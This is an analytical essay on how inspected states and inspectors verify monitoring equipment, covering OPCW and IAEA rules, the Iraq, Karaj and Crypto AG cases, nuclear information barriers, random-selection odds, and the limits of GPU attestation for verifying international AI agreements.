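A camera with replaceable cryptography needs a way to load new algorithms as well as new keys. It also needs spare memory, computing power and battery capacity, since the new algorithms may use more of each. The IAEA's computers have to accept both old and new signatures during the changeover, because inspectors cannot visit every plant at once. These features make the device more complicated, and an attacker could exploit the update mechanism.

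The IAEA would also have to update the camera before an attack on the old signature scheme became practical, because the camera uses that scheme to check that updates come from the IAEA. An attacker who could forge the old signatures could send the camera a fake update.

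## What the inspected state may check, and what its checks miss

Signatures and seals protect inspectors against tampering by the inspected state. The state also has reason for concern, because it lets outside electronics into its factories and may not know everything they do. The OPCW gives its members written rights to check equipment before an inspection, at the airport, on site and on departure, while the IAEA leaves much more to negotiation.

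### Before the inspectors arrive

The National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW, is responsible for familiarisation. Under the rule quoted in the OPCW's 2025 equipment list, the authority should have access to each item, and to information on how inspectors will use it, before anyone uses it in the country. If the Secretariat denies that access, the state may refuse the item.

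A state may refuse an item that the Secretariat would not show it, but the rule doesn't mention items that the state has examined and objects to. A state whose specialists found an unexplained chip in a device would have to argue that the device did not match its approved description.

The rule also doesn't specify how much access the inspected state gets. Access to "all the operational characteristics" could mean an afternoon's demonstration or a week examining the equipment with its case open. The state could reasonably ask to take a spare unit apart, and it is unclear whether a refusal would count as denying access.

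The Secretariat sent 17 invitations to familiarisation between May 2020 and August 2025, about three a year. It does not seem to publish how many governments accept. A government can ask for familiarisation at any time, but it usually gets only 30 days' notice before inspectors may use a new model.

### At the point of entry

The OPCW's *Procedures for the Inspection of Equipment* (1997), Conference decision C-I/DEC.7, describes the identity check in paragraph 29 of the Verification Annex. The papers attached to each item describe it, give its specifications, and explain how the Secretariat selected, calibrated and approved it. The inspected state's officials may repeat those procedures, so they can recalibrate an instrument instead of accepting a certificate.

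They may also examine the hardware and software of every item, using non-destructive tests. No check may stop a device from working, interfere with its functions or alter data it needs. Members of the inspection team must be present throughout. If the team leader thinks a check could harm the device, the leader tells the state's representative, who must take into account any suggestions the leader makes. The decision does not specify who settles a disagreement.

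Time is the tighter limit. According to the annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, these checks must not disrupt the inspection timetable, and the state must help the team reach the site within 12 hours of landing. A few hours are enough to compare a laptop's files with a list of hashes, but not to work out what an unfamiliar program does.

If the state excludes an item because its papers or marks are missing or it does not match its description, the item stays at the airport under joint seal until the team leaves. The inspection report records the exclusion and the state's reasons, which should discourage frivolous objections a little. But the team has to work without the item, and without the GC-MS it would lose most of its ability to analyse chemicals on site.

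### On site and on the way out

OPCW's *The Use of Approved Equipment During On-Site Inspections* (1997), decision C-I/DEC.50, entitles the inspected state to copies of any information the inspectors collect. This right does not cover system software and other OPCW data that the Secretariat has sealed and certified, if they are on a read-only medium. The state's officials may therefore examine this software at the airport but cannot demand a copy to study later.

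The state has more control in a challenge inspection, which another member requests because it suspects cheating. When the state manages the inspectors' access to sensitive areas, it may negotiate which types of equipment they use, in which buildings and for how long. It can then keep an instrument away from a secret process without proving that anything is wrong with the instrument.

Decision C-I/DEC.51, the OPCW's *Measures in Relation to Approved Equipment Following Completion of Inspection Activities* (1997), covers departure. If the state has reason to believe that a device still holds information unrelated to the inspection, it can ask for its removal. The remedies become more drastic if the two sides cannot solve the problem:

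1. The inspectors remove the information on site, by a method both sides accept.
2. The two sides seal the device and send it to the OPCW, where a representative of the state may watch the Secretariat remove the information.
3. In an exceptional case, the state keeps detachable parts, such as a disk, and supplies identical ones.
4. In a "very exceptional" case, the state keeps the whole device and replaces it.

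If the state cannot supply a replacement, it must pay the full cost within seven days of the team's departure. It must also dispose of whatever it kept, to the inspectors' satisfaction, before they leave the site, so it cannot use this procedure to acquire an instrument and dismantle it after they have gone.

These rules are a good defence against hidden memory, because an official who suspects that a laptop has stored more than it shows can keep the laptop, at a price, without finding the memory. The rules don't protect against a hidden transmitter, which would have sent its data before the equipment reached the airport.

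The rules can also leave inspectors without evidence. If an analysis finds none of the chemicals the team was looking for, the decision treats the sample, the computer file and the printouts as irrelevant, and the team may not keep them. The team can still send a sample away for analysis where it has the right to. If no sample is sent and the instrument missed an unusual nerve agent because its library is limited, nobody at headquarters could find the mistake by rechecking the data.

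### Iraq: a relay with extra antennas

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which oversaw Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War, monitored distant Iraqi sites with video cameras. In 1996 it had new equipment installed to send the pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report of 2 March 1999 in which sources said US technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. CBS News, also summarising the Post, described the technicians as intelligence operatives.

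The Post relied on unnamed US officials, and the White House and State Department refused to comment directly. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, UNSCOM's chairman Richard Butler and his predecessor Rolf Ekeus all denied knowing of any such operation. The hidden antennas are therefore a detailed but unproven allegation.

The US government did confirm a different operation. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services, at the request of UNSCOM, which wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. Time describes inspectors carrying Israeli-supplied scanners around the country in backpacks. By the end of 1997, Butler and his colleagues feared that an Iraqi search would expose them.

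A search at the point of entry is well suited to finding a scanner in a backpack, because the scanner is a separate object. If the OPCW's rules had applied, officials could have excluded it for not being on any approved list.

The relay's hidden function would have been much harder to detect. UNSCOM wanted the relay and had a legitimate use for it, so its papers would probably have been in order. An official comparing it with its description would have found that it sent video, as stated. Someone who opened the cabinet might have seen the antennas, but would have needed accurate drawings to know that they did not belong there. Scanning for stray radio signals would not have helped much either, since an antenna that only receives emits very little signal.

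If Butler and Ekeus were telling the truth, UNSCOM could not have warned Iraq and would have assured it in good faith that the equipment only carried pictures. An inspecting organisation's certificate is therefore unreliable if the organisation does not know what its suppliers and technicians have done.

The technicians also maintained the equipment, so they could have added something to it after any inspection on arrival. The OPCW's procedures provide for checks when a team arrives and when it leaves. That suits visits of a few days, but a relay that stays for years also needs checks after every repair.

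The UN panel that reviewed Iraqi disarmament in March 1999 recommended using UN staff as inspectors wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. This would reduce the risk of an inspector working for someone else, but the UN would still buy equipment that others had built.

### Karaj: examining a sample camera

Iran's suspicion of the cameras at Karaj was not absurd, given what newspapers had reported about Iraq. The New Arab's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021) reports that Iran told the IAEA that Iranian security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack on the site. Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*, he offered to let Iran inspect cameras with IAEA officials present. The two sides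 agreed to roughly that in December.

The suspicion was hard to reconcile with how the cameras were operating. In February 2021, Iran had suspended the extra inspections required by the 2015 nuclear deal. Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras kept recording, but the IAEA would receive the recordings only if the deal was restored. Saboteurs could not have obtained the pictures from the IAEA if it did not have them, so they would have needed an undeclared transmitter in a camera or someone at the workshop with access to the camera.

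Opening a sample camera is a sensible way to look for an undeclared transmitter. Finding none is good evidence about the design, but weaker evidence about the four cameras that had been in the workshop, because someone could have modified those individually. The IAEA also supplied the sample, so a suspicious state might wonder whether the agency had picked a clean one. Letting Iran choose at random from the IAEA's stock would have addressed that concern.

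Iran had held the original cameras, one of them destroyed, for about ten weeks before it showed them to the IAEA. If it examined them in that time, it does not seem to have published any findings, and no result of the December examination seems to be public either. Iran let the IAEA install the replacements, which suggests that its specialists found nothing alarming, or that it no longer considered the dispute worth the diplomatic harm.

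The sample could not settle the IAEA's complaint about the missing recording. Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site* reports that an Iranian official rejected the IAEA's account of the camera's memory. A joint examination of the original cameras soon after the attack could have addressed both sides' suspicions, at least if someone had sealed the cameras when they were removed.

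Meanwhile, the workshop had no working IAEA cameras. In a letter on 16 September, the IAEA (2021) told Iran that the cameras had to be replaced before Iran resumed making rotor tubes and bellows, two centrifuge parts. Iran refused to let the IAEA replace them until the security checks were finished, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran allows new inspections, says IAEA 'condemns' alleged Israeli attack* (2021). The examination of the sample began 94 days after the letter. Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished* (2021) reports that the IAEA could not verify whether production had resumed.

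Iran argued that it had no legal duty to allow the replacement of the Karaj cameras. The cameras were part of the monitoring under the nuclear deal, so the case is poor evidence of what a state may demand under an ordinary safeguards agreement. Under such an agreement, the state's clearest power is to give or refuse consent to installation. The IAEA does not seem to have published an equivalent of the OPCW's 1997 decisions, although its arrangements with individual states may include similar checks.

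| | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Examination before use | A right of every member | By arrangement, as at Karaj |
| Ground for refusing equipment | Denied access, missing papers or marks, or a mismatch with the description | No agreement to install it |
| Time limit on the state's checks | The inspection timetable | None applied at Karaj |

A state inspected by the IAEA can therefore refuse a camera without finding anything wrong with it. A state inspected by the OPCW has more rights to examine equipment but fewer rights to refuse it.

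### Crypto AG: a matching label on a suspect device

On 13 August 2015 the OPCW notified its members of three encryption devices from a Swiss company, Crypto AG. The OPCW's 2016 list names them as a mobile device for a Samsung phone, a desktop unit and a mobile data encryptor. All three came under the entry for "secure voice telephones", and inspectors could deploy them from 13 September 2015. Inspectors have a right to talk to headquarters in code throughout their stay.

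In February 2020, the Washington Post and German and Swiss broadcasters revealed who had owned Crypto AG. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each owned half of the company from 12 June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from 30 June 1994. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto AG Unmasked* dates the company's winding-up to 2018. If these dates are right, the CIA was the company's sole owner when the OPCW bought from it.

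In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, Schneier (2020) quotes the Washington Post's finding that intelligence agencies rigged Crypto AG's machines so that they could easily break its customers' codes. According to SecurityWeek, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded that the company had exported "vulnerable" machines for years. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland itself had been able to read messages from manipulated devices since 2002.

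This evidence concerns the company's practice over decades, not the three 2015 models specifically, so it does not show that anyone had weakened the OPCW's devices. The OPCW's 2020 list, which is current as of 11 February, the day the story broke, still includes the devices without comment. By October 2025 the OPCW had marked all three as no longer in use, without giving a date or a reason. It may have retired them in response to the news, or because they were old phones whose manufacturer had disappeared.

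If one of the phones had contained a deliberately weak cipher, these checks would have missed it. The label and papers would still have read "Crypto AG", and a test call would have gone through. An official who recorded the encrypted signal would have heard the same noise as from a strong cipher. The software would have matched the Secretariat's verified copy, because that copy would have had the same weakness.

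More than 100 countries bought Crypto AG's machines, according to Swissinfo. They owned the machines and could open them at any time, whereas an official at an airport has only a few hours, yet the operation went on for decades. Some buyers may have noticed something and kept quiet, but the case is strong evidence against relying on familiarisation alone to expose a flaw built in by the manufacturer.

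Checking the supplier might have been more useful. Schneier writes that people had long known Crypto AG was weakening equipment for the Americans, and that the new documents mainly supplied the details. In 2015 the OPCW could have chosen a company without that reputation. The firm's being based in Switzerland was no protection; Swissinfo reports that Swiss intelligence had known of the CIA's role since 1993.

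A compromised phone would have harmed both the OPCW and the inspected state, because a third government could have listened to inspectors reporting what they had found at a chemical plant, including any trade secrets they mentioned. Inspectors and hosts usually worry about each other, but in this case examining the phone together would have served them both.

### How far the state should be able to look

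In all three cases the worry is about a function that the paperwork would not mention. The checks differ in how well they could find one:

| Check | Extra antenna in a relay | Undeclared transmitter in a camera | Weak cipher in a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and marks | No | No | No |
| Opening the case | Possibly, with accurate drawings | Probably, unless it is inside a chip | No |
| Comparing software with a verified copy | No | Only if it needs altered software | No, if the copy has the same flaw |
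| Expert study of the full design and a unit | Probably | Probably | Probably, but not certainly |

Only the last row is promising for all three, and it requires the inspecting organisation to disclose the most. A well-designed device should stay secure as long as its keys stay secret, so the usual objection to disclosure, that a state which understands a device will know how to defeat it, is less of a worry for such a device.

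Letting the state examine a unit that inspectors will use is risky, because someone left alone with a camera overnight could try to extract its keys or add a component. The state can learn most of what it needs from a spare that inspectors will never use, as long as it can check that the spare matches the units in service.

Not every device is so well designed, and disclosing even a good design to the inspected state carries a risk. The state will complain if it finds a hidden microphone, but if it finds a way to feed a camera false pictures, it has every reason to keep that secret for later use. The inspecting organisation therefore cannot treat silence after an examination as a sign that the device is secure. Its own specialists still need to search for weaknesses, preferably before the state does.

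The other risk is that the inspected state uses its checks to cause delay. At the OPCW, the timetable for each inspection limits how long officials can argue at the airport. They can still misuse the right to exclude equipment, particularly where the Secretariat has interpreted an entry on the approved list too broadly. The GPS entry, for example, forbids emitting signals, so an official looking for a pretext could cite it to exclude the AirTag. At Karaj there was no such timetable, and Iran could make the IAEA wait for as long as the investigation lasted.

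One sensible test of a state's good faith is how early it raised its concern. A state that had years to ask for a demonstration but first objects when the inspectors arrive deserves less patience than one that asked to see the device as soon as it received the notice. This test can't be absolute, because serious evidence can appear late. For example, the news about Crypto AG's ownership came four and a half years after the OPCW's notice.

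A government that wanted to exclude the phones the next morning would have had good reason to do so but a weak legal case, because the phones still had their paperwork and were the same models the Secretariat had described in 2015. The government's best argument would probably have been that a phone made by a company the CIA owned was not a "secure voice telephone".

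## Equipment that neither side trusts: joint design and random selection

Inspectors who doubt an OPCW or IAEA instrument can usually examine it again after the inspection, but not when the measurement contains secrets. A detector that has measured a nuclear warhead may hold data about the warhead's design, so no nuclear-armed state will let foreign inspectors take the detector home and open it.

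The usual remedy is an information barrier, which is hardware and software that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result, such as a green light for yes or a red one for no. The OPCW's blinding software is a mild version. For warheads the barrier has to be much stricter, partly for legal reasons. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) points out that Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. They could not show the raw data to IAEA inspectors even if they wanted to.

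An inspector who sees raw neutron counts may notice that they look wrong. An inspector who sees only a green light can't tell whether the device is working, because a lamp wired straight to a battery would look the same. The inspectors therefore need to know the device very well before anyone uses it. But each side wants to be the last to examine it in private, which would give the host a chance to rewire the lamp or the inspectors a chance to add a transmitter.

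The IAEA's usual inspector-driven practice fails here because the agency could not get the device back to find out what the state had done to it.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which Russia had proposed. They wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that plutonium from surplus weapons was what its owners declared, and that it was not used in weapons again, without learning how the weapons worked.

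Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design on which the three sides' experts provisionally agreed. The device, called the AVNG, uses much the same neutron counters and gamma-ray detectors as ordinary safeguards. It answers three questions about a sealed container:

1. Does it contain plutonium?
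2. Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material?
3. Is there more plutonium than an agreed threshold?

The specification omits nearly everything the device doesn't need. Its computers have no hard drives, hold secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and run software from read-only chips. The operator controls the device with a few simple switches. A separate circuit, the security watchdog, cuts the power if anyone opens the device in secure mode.

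In secure mode the inspectors see only the lights. The device also has an open mode for unclassified material, which shows them the full data so they can check that the lights are right. This check is useful evidence about secure mode only if the device behaves identically in both modes, so the design keeps the measuring equipment from receiving any signal about which mode is on.

Inspectors can test the device only with unclassified plutonium, which may be quite different from the weapons material. Hidden software could therefore still detect a test from the radiation.

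US laboratories built two early prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. The prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic information, and the teams lost a lot of time looking for the causes. An inspector would have had trouble telling such a fault from sabotage. Langner and colleagues suggest showing the host error codes on a private display, which would make repairs easier but give the inspectors one more part to worry about.

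The parties also had to settle who would supply the device. If the IAEA did, Mayhew writes, the American or Russian authorities would examine it by undisclosed methods, and might reject it without giving a reason or even returning it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to confirm that they had not tampered with it. The three sides agreed they would have to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together. Before they had done this, the United States and Russia declared the initiative's task fulfilled in 2002.

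### Three days at Sarov

American and Russian laboratories continued the work without the IAEA. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute at Sarov, built an AVNG under a contract with its US counterparts and demonstrated it in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes the demonstration.

The American observers sat in a conference room in an open part of the site, followed the tests by telephone and watched the video in the afternoons. To check that the video was genuine, they called the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over something unpredictable, such as an airline baggage tag, which had to appear in that day's recording.

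The device showed the correct lights every time. It passed a 3.5-kilogram plutonium source on all three criteria, failed 1-kilogram sources on mass because they were below the 2-kilogram threshold, and rejected an imitation source that contained no plutonium. It also shut down when the operators opened a door or cut the power.

The test was less demanding than it sounds. VNIIEF had a fourth plutonium source, with a mass of 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, right on both thresholds. It would have been the hardest to judge, but the published account lists no measurement of it. The operators made only one plutonium measurement in secure mode. They took a source they had just measured in open mode, filled in the groove that marked its container as unclassified, and measured it again, so a device that merely repeated its last answer would have passed.

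Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, in *AVNG Authentication Features*, accept that authentication will generally not give absolute confidence and recommend many layers of partial assurance. The Americans' best layer of assurance was probably their familiarity with the design, which they had reviewed with the Russians for years. The IAEA would still have to authenticate the device for itself.

Even the American role was limited. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues wrote that the project had explored some issues in joint development "rather than being a true joint development".

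### The British-Norwegian barrier

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. They describe the project as the first collaboration in this field between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. Each country built a prototype from the same design. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a battery-powered unit that analyses gamma rays from a sealed container, shows a green or red light and immediately deletes the data.

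The builders used ordinary commercial components and divided the electronics into modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and take the original away to examine. After a measurement, the inspectors could still get back every module except the one that processed the data.

In June 2009, the same month as the Sarov demonstration, the two countries tested the prototypes at a mock weapons plant in Norway. They swapped roles to reduce the risk of leaking real secrets, so Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland and Britain supplied the inspectors. On all four occasions, the barrier confirmed the presence of the "plutonium", which was actually radioactive cobalt. The inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the declared weapon through its dismantlement.

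It is hard to see how the equipment could have justified that confidence. The host had supplied everything used in the high-security area, and the players assumed that it had passed authentication. Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls. The barrier also could not show that the object was a weapon, since a container of plutonium is not necessarily a warhead. Norway and Britain call this the initialisation problem, and they had not solved it.

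The next exercise, held in 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment with Norwegian inspectors, went worse. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that security rules kept the hosts from discussing how the weapon container was built. The inspectors therefore could not judge how easily someone might fool the detector, and they left without a suitable plan for using it.

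The teams then tested the barrier with real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and improved its accuracy afterwards. They also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read, but a compiler has to translate it into instructions for the chip, so the inspectors must trust the compiler too. Assembly code is tedious to read but much closer to what the chip runs. The 2015 paper does not choose between them. It calls the barrier a research tool and warns that using it in real inspections would be challenging.

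### Choosing units at random

The British-Norwegian module swap is a small version of random selection. In MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, the host presents several identical copies of a device, and the inspectors choose some to use and others to take apart. The 2012 paper by MacArthur and colleagues combines this with joint design:

1. Both sides design the device together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
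2. The host examines several finished units in private and certifies them all.
3. The inspectors choose one unit at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. The rest go into storage under joint seal as spares.
4. The inspectors take the second group apart in their own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the chosen unit together at the host's facility.
6. They use it for the measurement.

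Each side examines equipment in private, but they examine different units. The host has certified the unit that measures the warhead, and the inspectors never need to open it. They open other units, which have never been exposed to secret information. A host that wants to cheat has to alter units before it knows which ones the inspectors will open.

The chance of catching such a host depends on how many units there are (N), how many the host has altered (k) and how many the inspectors open (n). The chance of finding at least one altered unit is:

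1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to pick n units out of N, and C(N − k, n) is the number of those picks that contain no altered unit. With 20 units, 2 of them altered, there are 15,504 ways to pick five. Of these, 8,568 contain neither altered unit, so the inspectors have about a 45% chance of finding at least one.

A 45% chance of detection sounds poor, but the host also needs the inspectors to pick an altered unit for the measurement. If they use only one unit, the odds look like this:

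| Units opened, out of 20 with 2 altered | Inspectors find an altered unit | Inspectors find nothing and use an altered unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 45% | 7% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |

Altering more units doesn't help the host much. If the inspectors open five units, the host's best choice is to alter three, which gives it an 8% chance of success and a 60% chance of getting caught, a risk few governments would take.

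The odds change if the inspectors use all the remaining units, for example at many sites, because any altered unit they did not open is then in service somewhere. If two of 2,000 units were altered, opening ten would give only about a 1% chance of finding either one.

### What the formula assumes

The host must not be able to influence which unit is chosen. A fair draw is easy to run, but the host could still declare the chosen unit faulty on the morning of the inspection and offer a replacement of its own choosing. Any replacement should therefore be drawn at random from the sealed spares.

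Random selection also requires that nobody swap units after the draw. MacArthur and colleagues regard this as the difficult part, particularly for a large machine deep inside the host's country. They warn that random selection is not a panacea, because it eases the limits on time and access but makes the equipment harder to track. Smaller modules are cheaper to duplicate and easier to ship home, but also easier to lose sight of. *Defining the questions*, a research agenda on authentication in arms control, lists sleight-of-hand substitution and visual diversions among the neglected problems.

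The British-Norwegian exercise produced a cheap way to detect swapped seals. The host supplied the seals, but the inspectors stuck their own glitter to them, photographed the pattern and compared photographs later. Because the pattern was random, the host could not have prepared a matching seal in advance.

Finally, opening an altered unit has to reveal the alteration. If two of 20 units are altered and five are opened, the chance of detection is 45% when the laboratory always recognises an altered unit, but about 24% when it recognises one only half the time.

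The inspectors may also open their units only after the measurement. If they then find an alteration, they have caught the host cheating, but they still don't know whether the unit they used was altered too.

Random selection is also complex and expensive, according to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which advise using it "when necessary". In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues wrote that its practical details were "not well understood".

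### A flaw in every copy

The formula covers only units that differ from the agreed design. If the design itself is flawed, all 20 units have the flaw, and inspectors would not find it by comparing the units with the drawings, even if they opened every one. A weak cipher built into every phone of one Crypto AG model would have been a flaw of this kind.

An opaque chip causes the same problem even when the circuit around it is simple. If the laboratory cannot read the chip, it cannot find a hidden function in it, however many units it samples. This problem would be acute for AI chips that both sides need to trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that when one side doesn't trust a chip's designer, it has to check both that the chip matches the design and that the design has no backdoor. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. The paper suggests stripping and scanning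 a random sample of chips, perhaps only the parts that matter most for security, but this would only check whether the chips match the design.

Joint design is supposed to deal with the second by having both sides' experts study the plans before anyone builds anything, but this works only if the experts can understand them. Norway and Britain reported in 2010 that their barrier was becoming more complicated and would probably continue to do so as they added functions. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that people add "a bell and a whistle here or there" until nobody completely understands the device.

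Moritz Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier around an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a current chip. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its complete circuit.

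The device doesn't ask about plutonium ratios. It compares an object's gamma rays with a template, a recording from an object that both sides accept as genuine. The software sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy bands and calculates:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the count in a band for the object, and Tᵢ is the count for the template. A band with 10,200 counts against 10,000 in the template adds 200² / 10,000 = 4 to the total. If the total exceeds an agreed limit, the object fails. The check takes two to three minutes at the count rates Kütt and Glaser expect in an inspection. They tested the method with small laboratory sources, not weapons material.

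They give two arguments for old hardware. It has so little processing power that a hidden program would struggle to fit, and nobody in the 1970s would have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that did not yet exist. The second argument applies only to chips made at that time, and manufacturers still make the 6502, so a newly made one could have been altered. But the 6502's features are large enough that a laboratory can compare a random sample of chips with the known circuit. Opening a unit would then have a good chance of revealing an alteration, as the formula requires.

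The rest of the device needs the same scrutiny. It includes a more complicated chip that turns the detector's signal into numbers, and a ready-made high-voltage supply that the designers say they could replace with simple parts. The template is secret, so someone has to store it securely between inspections.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* describes a barrier that uses analogue circuits instead of a digital processor. In tests, the barrier accepted genuine highly enriched uranium and rejected a fake made of depleted uranium. Inspectors can check analogue parts more easily than a modern processor, although they would still have to make sure nobody had swapped any of the parts.

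*Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* argues that all but the simplest measurements need a complex processor, and proposes a general-purpose barrier that different instruments could share. Inspectors would then have one complicated device to study instead of several, but a flaw in it would affect every instrument that used it.

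## What an AI attestation tool does and what would need testing

An AI chip that produces an attestation is both the instrument and the thing under inspection, whereas an information barrier is a separate instrument that inspectors point at a warhead. The inspected state may have owned the chip for years before any inspector reads a report from it.

Companies developed attestation for cloud computing. A bank that rents a computer, for example, wants to know before it sends any data that the machine is genuine and is running the expected software. Several proposals would use attestation reports to convince a foreign government. No international body uses attestation this way as of December 2026, so the evidence comes from commercial products, laboratory attacks and designs on paper.

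### One report from an Nvidia H100

Nvidia, the American company that designs the H100 AI chip, has published only outlines of how its attestation works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest by intercepting messages between the chip and its software. A report reaches the verifier, the program that checks it, in five steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different key, and nobody can change it later. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
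2. When the chip starts, permanent code loads the first piece of replaceable firmware, and the chip checks Nvidia's signature on it. The chip then mixes its fused secret with measurements (hashes) of the firmware to create a second key, the attestation key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because compromised software on the server could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
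4. The verifier requests a report and includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can reply with an old one. The chip returns 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and signs them with the attestation key.
5. The verifier downloads the reference values for that version of the firmware and driver, checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares them with the records. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

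These records cover the chip's firmware and settings, not the AI model or the program that trains it. Evidence about the model and the program has to come from the server's main processor, usually made by Intel or AMD, which signs a separate report on the software present when a protected virtual machine starts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes using the two reports together on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Intel states in its documentation that trust in the AI chip depends on the main processor, so a flaw in one company's product can undermine the other's report.

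### From approved code to a treaty claim

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors have a valid report from every chip the state has declared. They have good evidence that the chips are genuine and started with approved software, but they still don't know whether anyone has broken the agreement.

Approved software may be a general toolkit that runs whatever code it is given after it starts, so its hash is the same whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Inspectors could limit approval to narrow programs, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking workload code that may be deliberately obfuscated among the field's unsolved problems.

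A state could also disguise training as ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that measurements such as power consumption would expose this, although temporary access to the code would help. They find limits on cabling more promising. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but an outside link only fast enough for text. The chips could then serve users but not efficiently join a larger training run, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

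The other approach, compute accounting, is to add up what the chips have done. A data centre keeps a register of its workloads, and inspectors check that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a violation. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that, a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors need to account for only 21% of them to rule out such a run. If the state has ten such sites and can train across all of them, inspectors need to account for 92%. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread its training in this way, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

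Undeclared chips are harder still, because a chip in a secret building sends no report and the declared chips' reports do not reveal that it exists. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, points out that attestation improves security only if the verifier grants or withholds something based on the result. A bank can withhold its data from a machine that fails attestation, but inspectors have nothing to withhold from a data centre they do not know about. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory, since the supply chain is narrow, instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

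Attestation is better suited to more modest claims, such as the claim that a company is running the same model two governments tested. If the measured software includes the model's code and weights, the reports from the test and from later use should match. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions to be available soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

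### What an approving body would have to examine

Nvidia controls most of the evidence for its own chips:

| Part | What an approving body would need to establish | Who controls it today |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | It matches its design, and the design has no hidden functions | Nvidia designs it; contractors such as TSMC make it |
| Main processor | The same | Intel or AMD |
| Firmware | It measures everything relevant and reports it correctly | Nvidia writes and signs it |
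| Signing keys | No copies exist, and nobody can get a certificate for a fake chip | Nvidia, for the AI chip |
| Verifier software | It rejects every report it should reject | Nvidia runs a cloud service; users can also run a local verifier |
| Reference values | They describe firmware that someone independent has examined | Nvidia writes, signs and hosts them |
| Enclosure | Nobody can reach the memory, cables or chip unnoticed | The data centre's operator |

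Inspectors could run their own verifier, but this would not make them independent of Nvidia. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* lists the company's own services for reference values and for checking whether a certificate is still valid. Intel's documentation confirms that even a local verifier depends on these services. According to its privacy notice, Nvidia also collects the internet address and unique identity of each chip that uses the service. If inspectors used it to check a Chinese data centre, Nvidia, an American company, would gradually acquire a list of the chips there.

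As with the software on the OPCW's laptops, a matching hash does not rule out a flaw in the approved version. An audit of the H100's firmware would have to cover a lot of closed code. When Gu and colleagues scanned the chip's 16-megabyte control area in protected mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned nonzero values. Not all of those fields are publicly documented. They may be harmless controls for managing the chip, and the team has asked Nvidia to explain them.

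Gu and colleagues also found that some messages between the processor and the chip have encrypted contents but readable labels. Someone who controls the server could alter these labels to repeat, reorder or omit commands. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. They could not assess the path that carries most users' programs and data, because Nvidia has not published the code.

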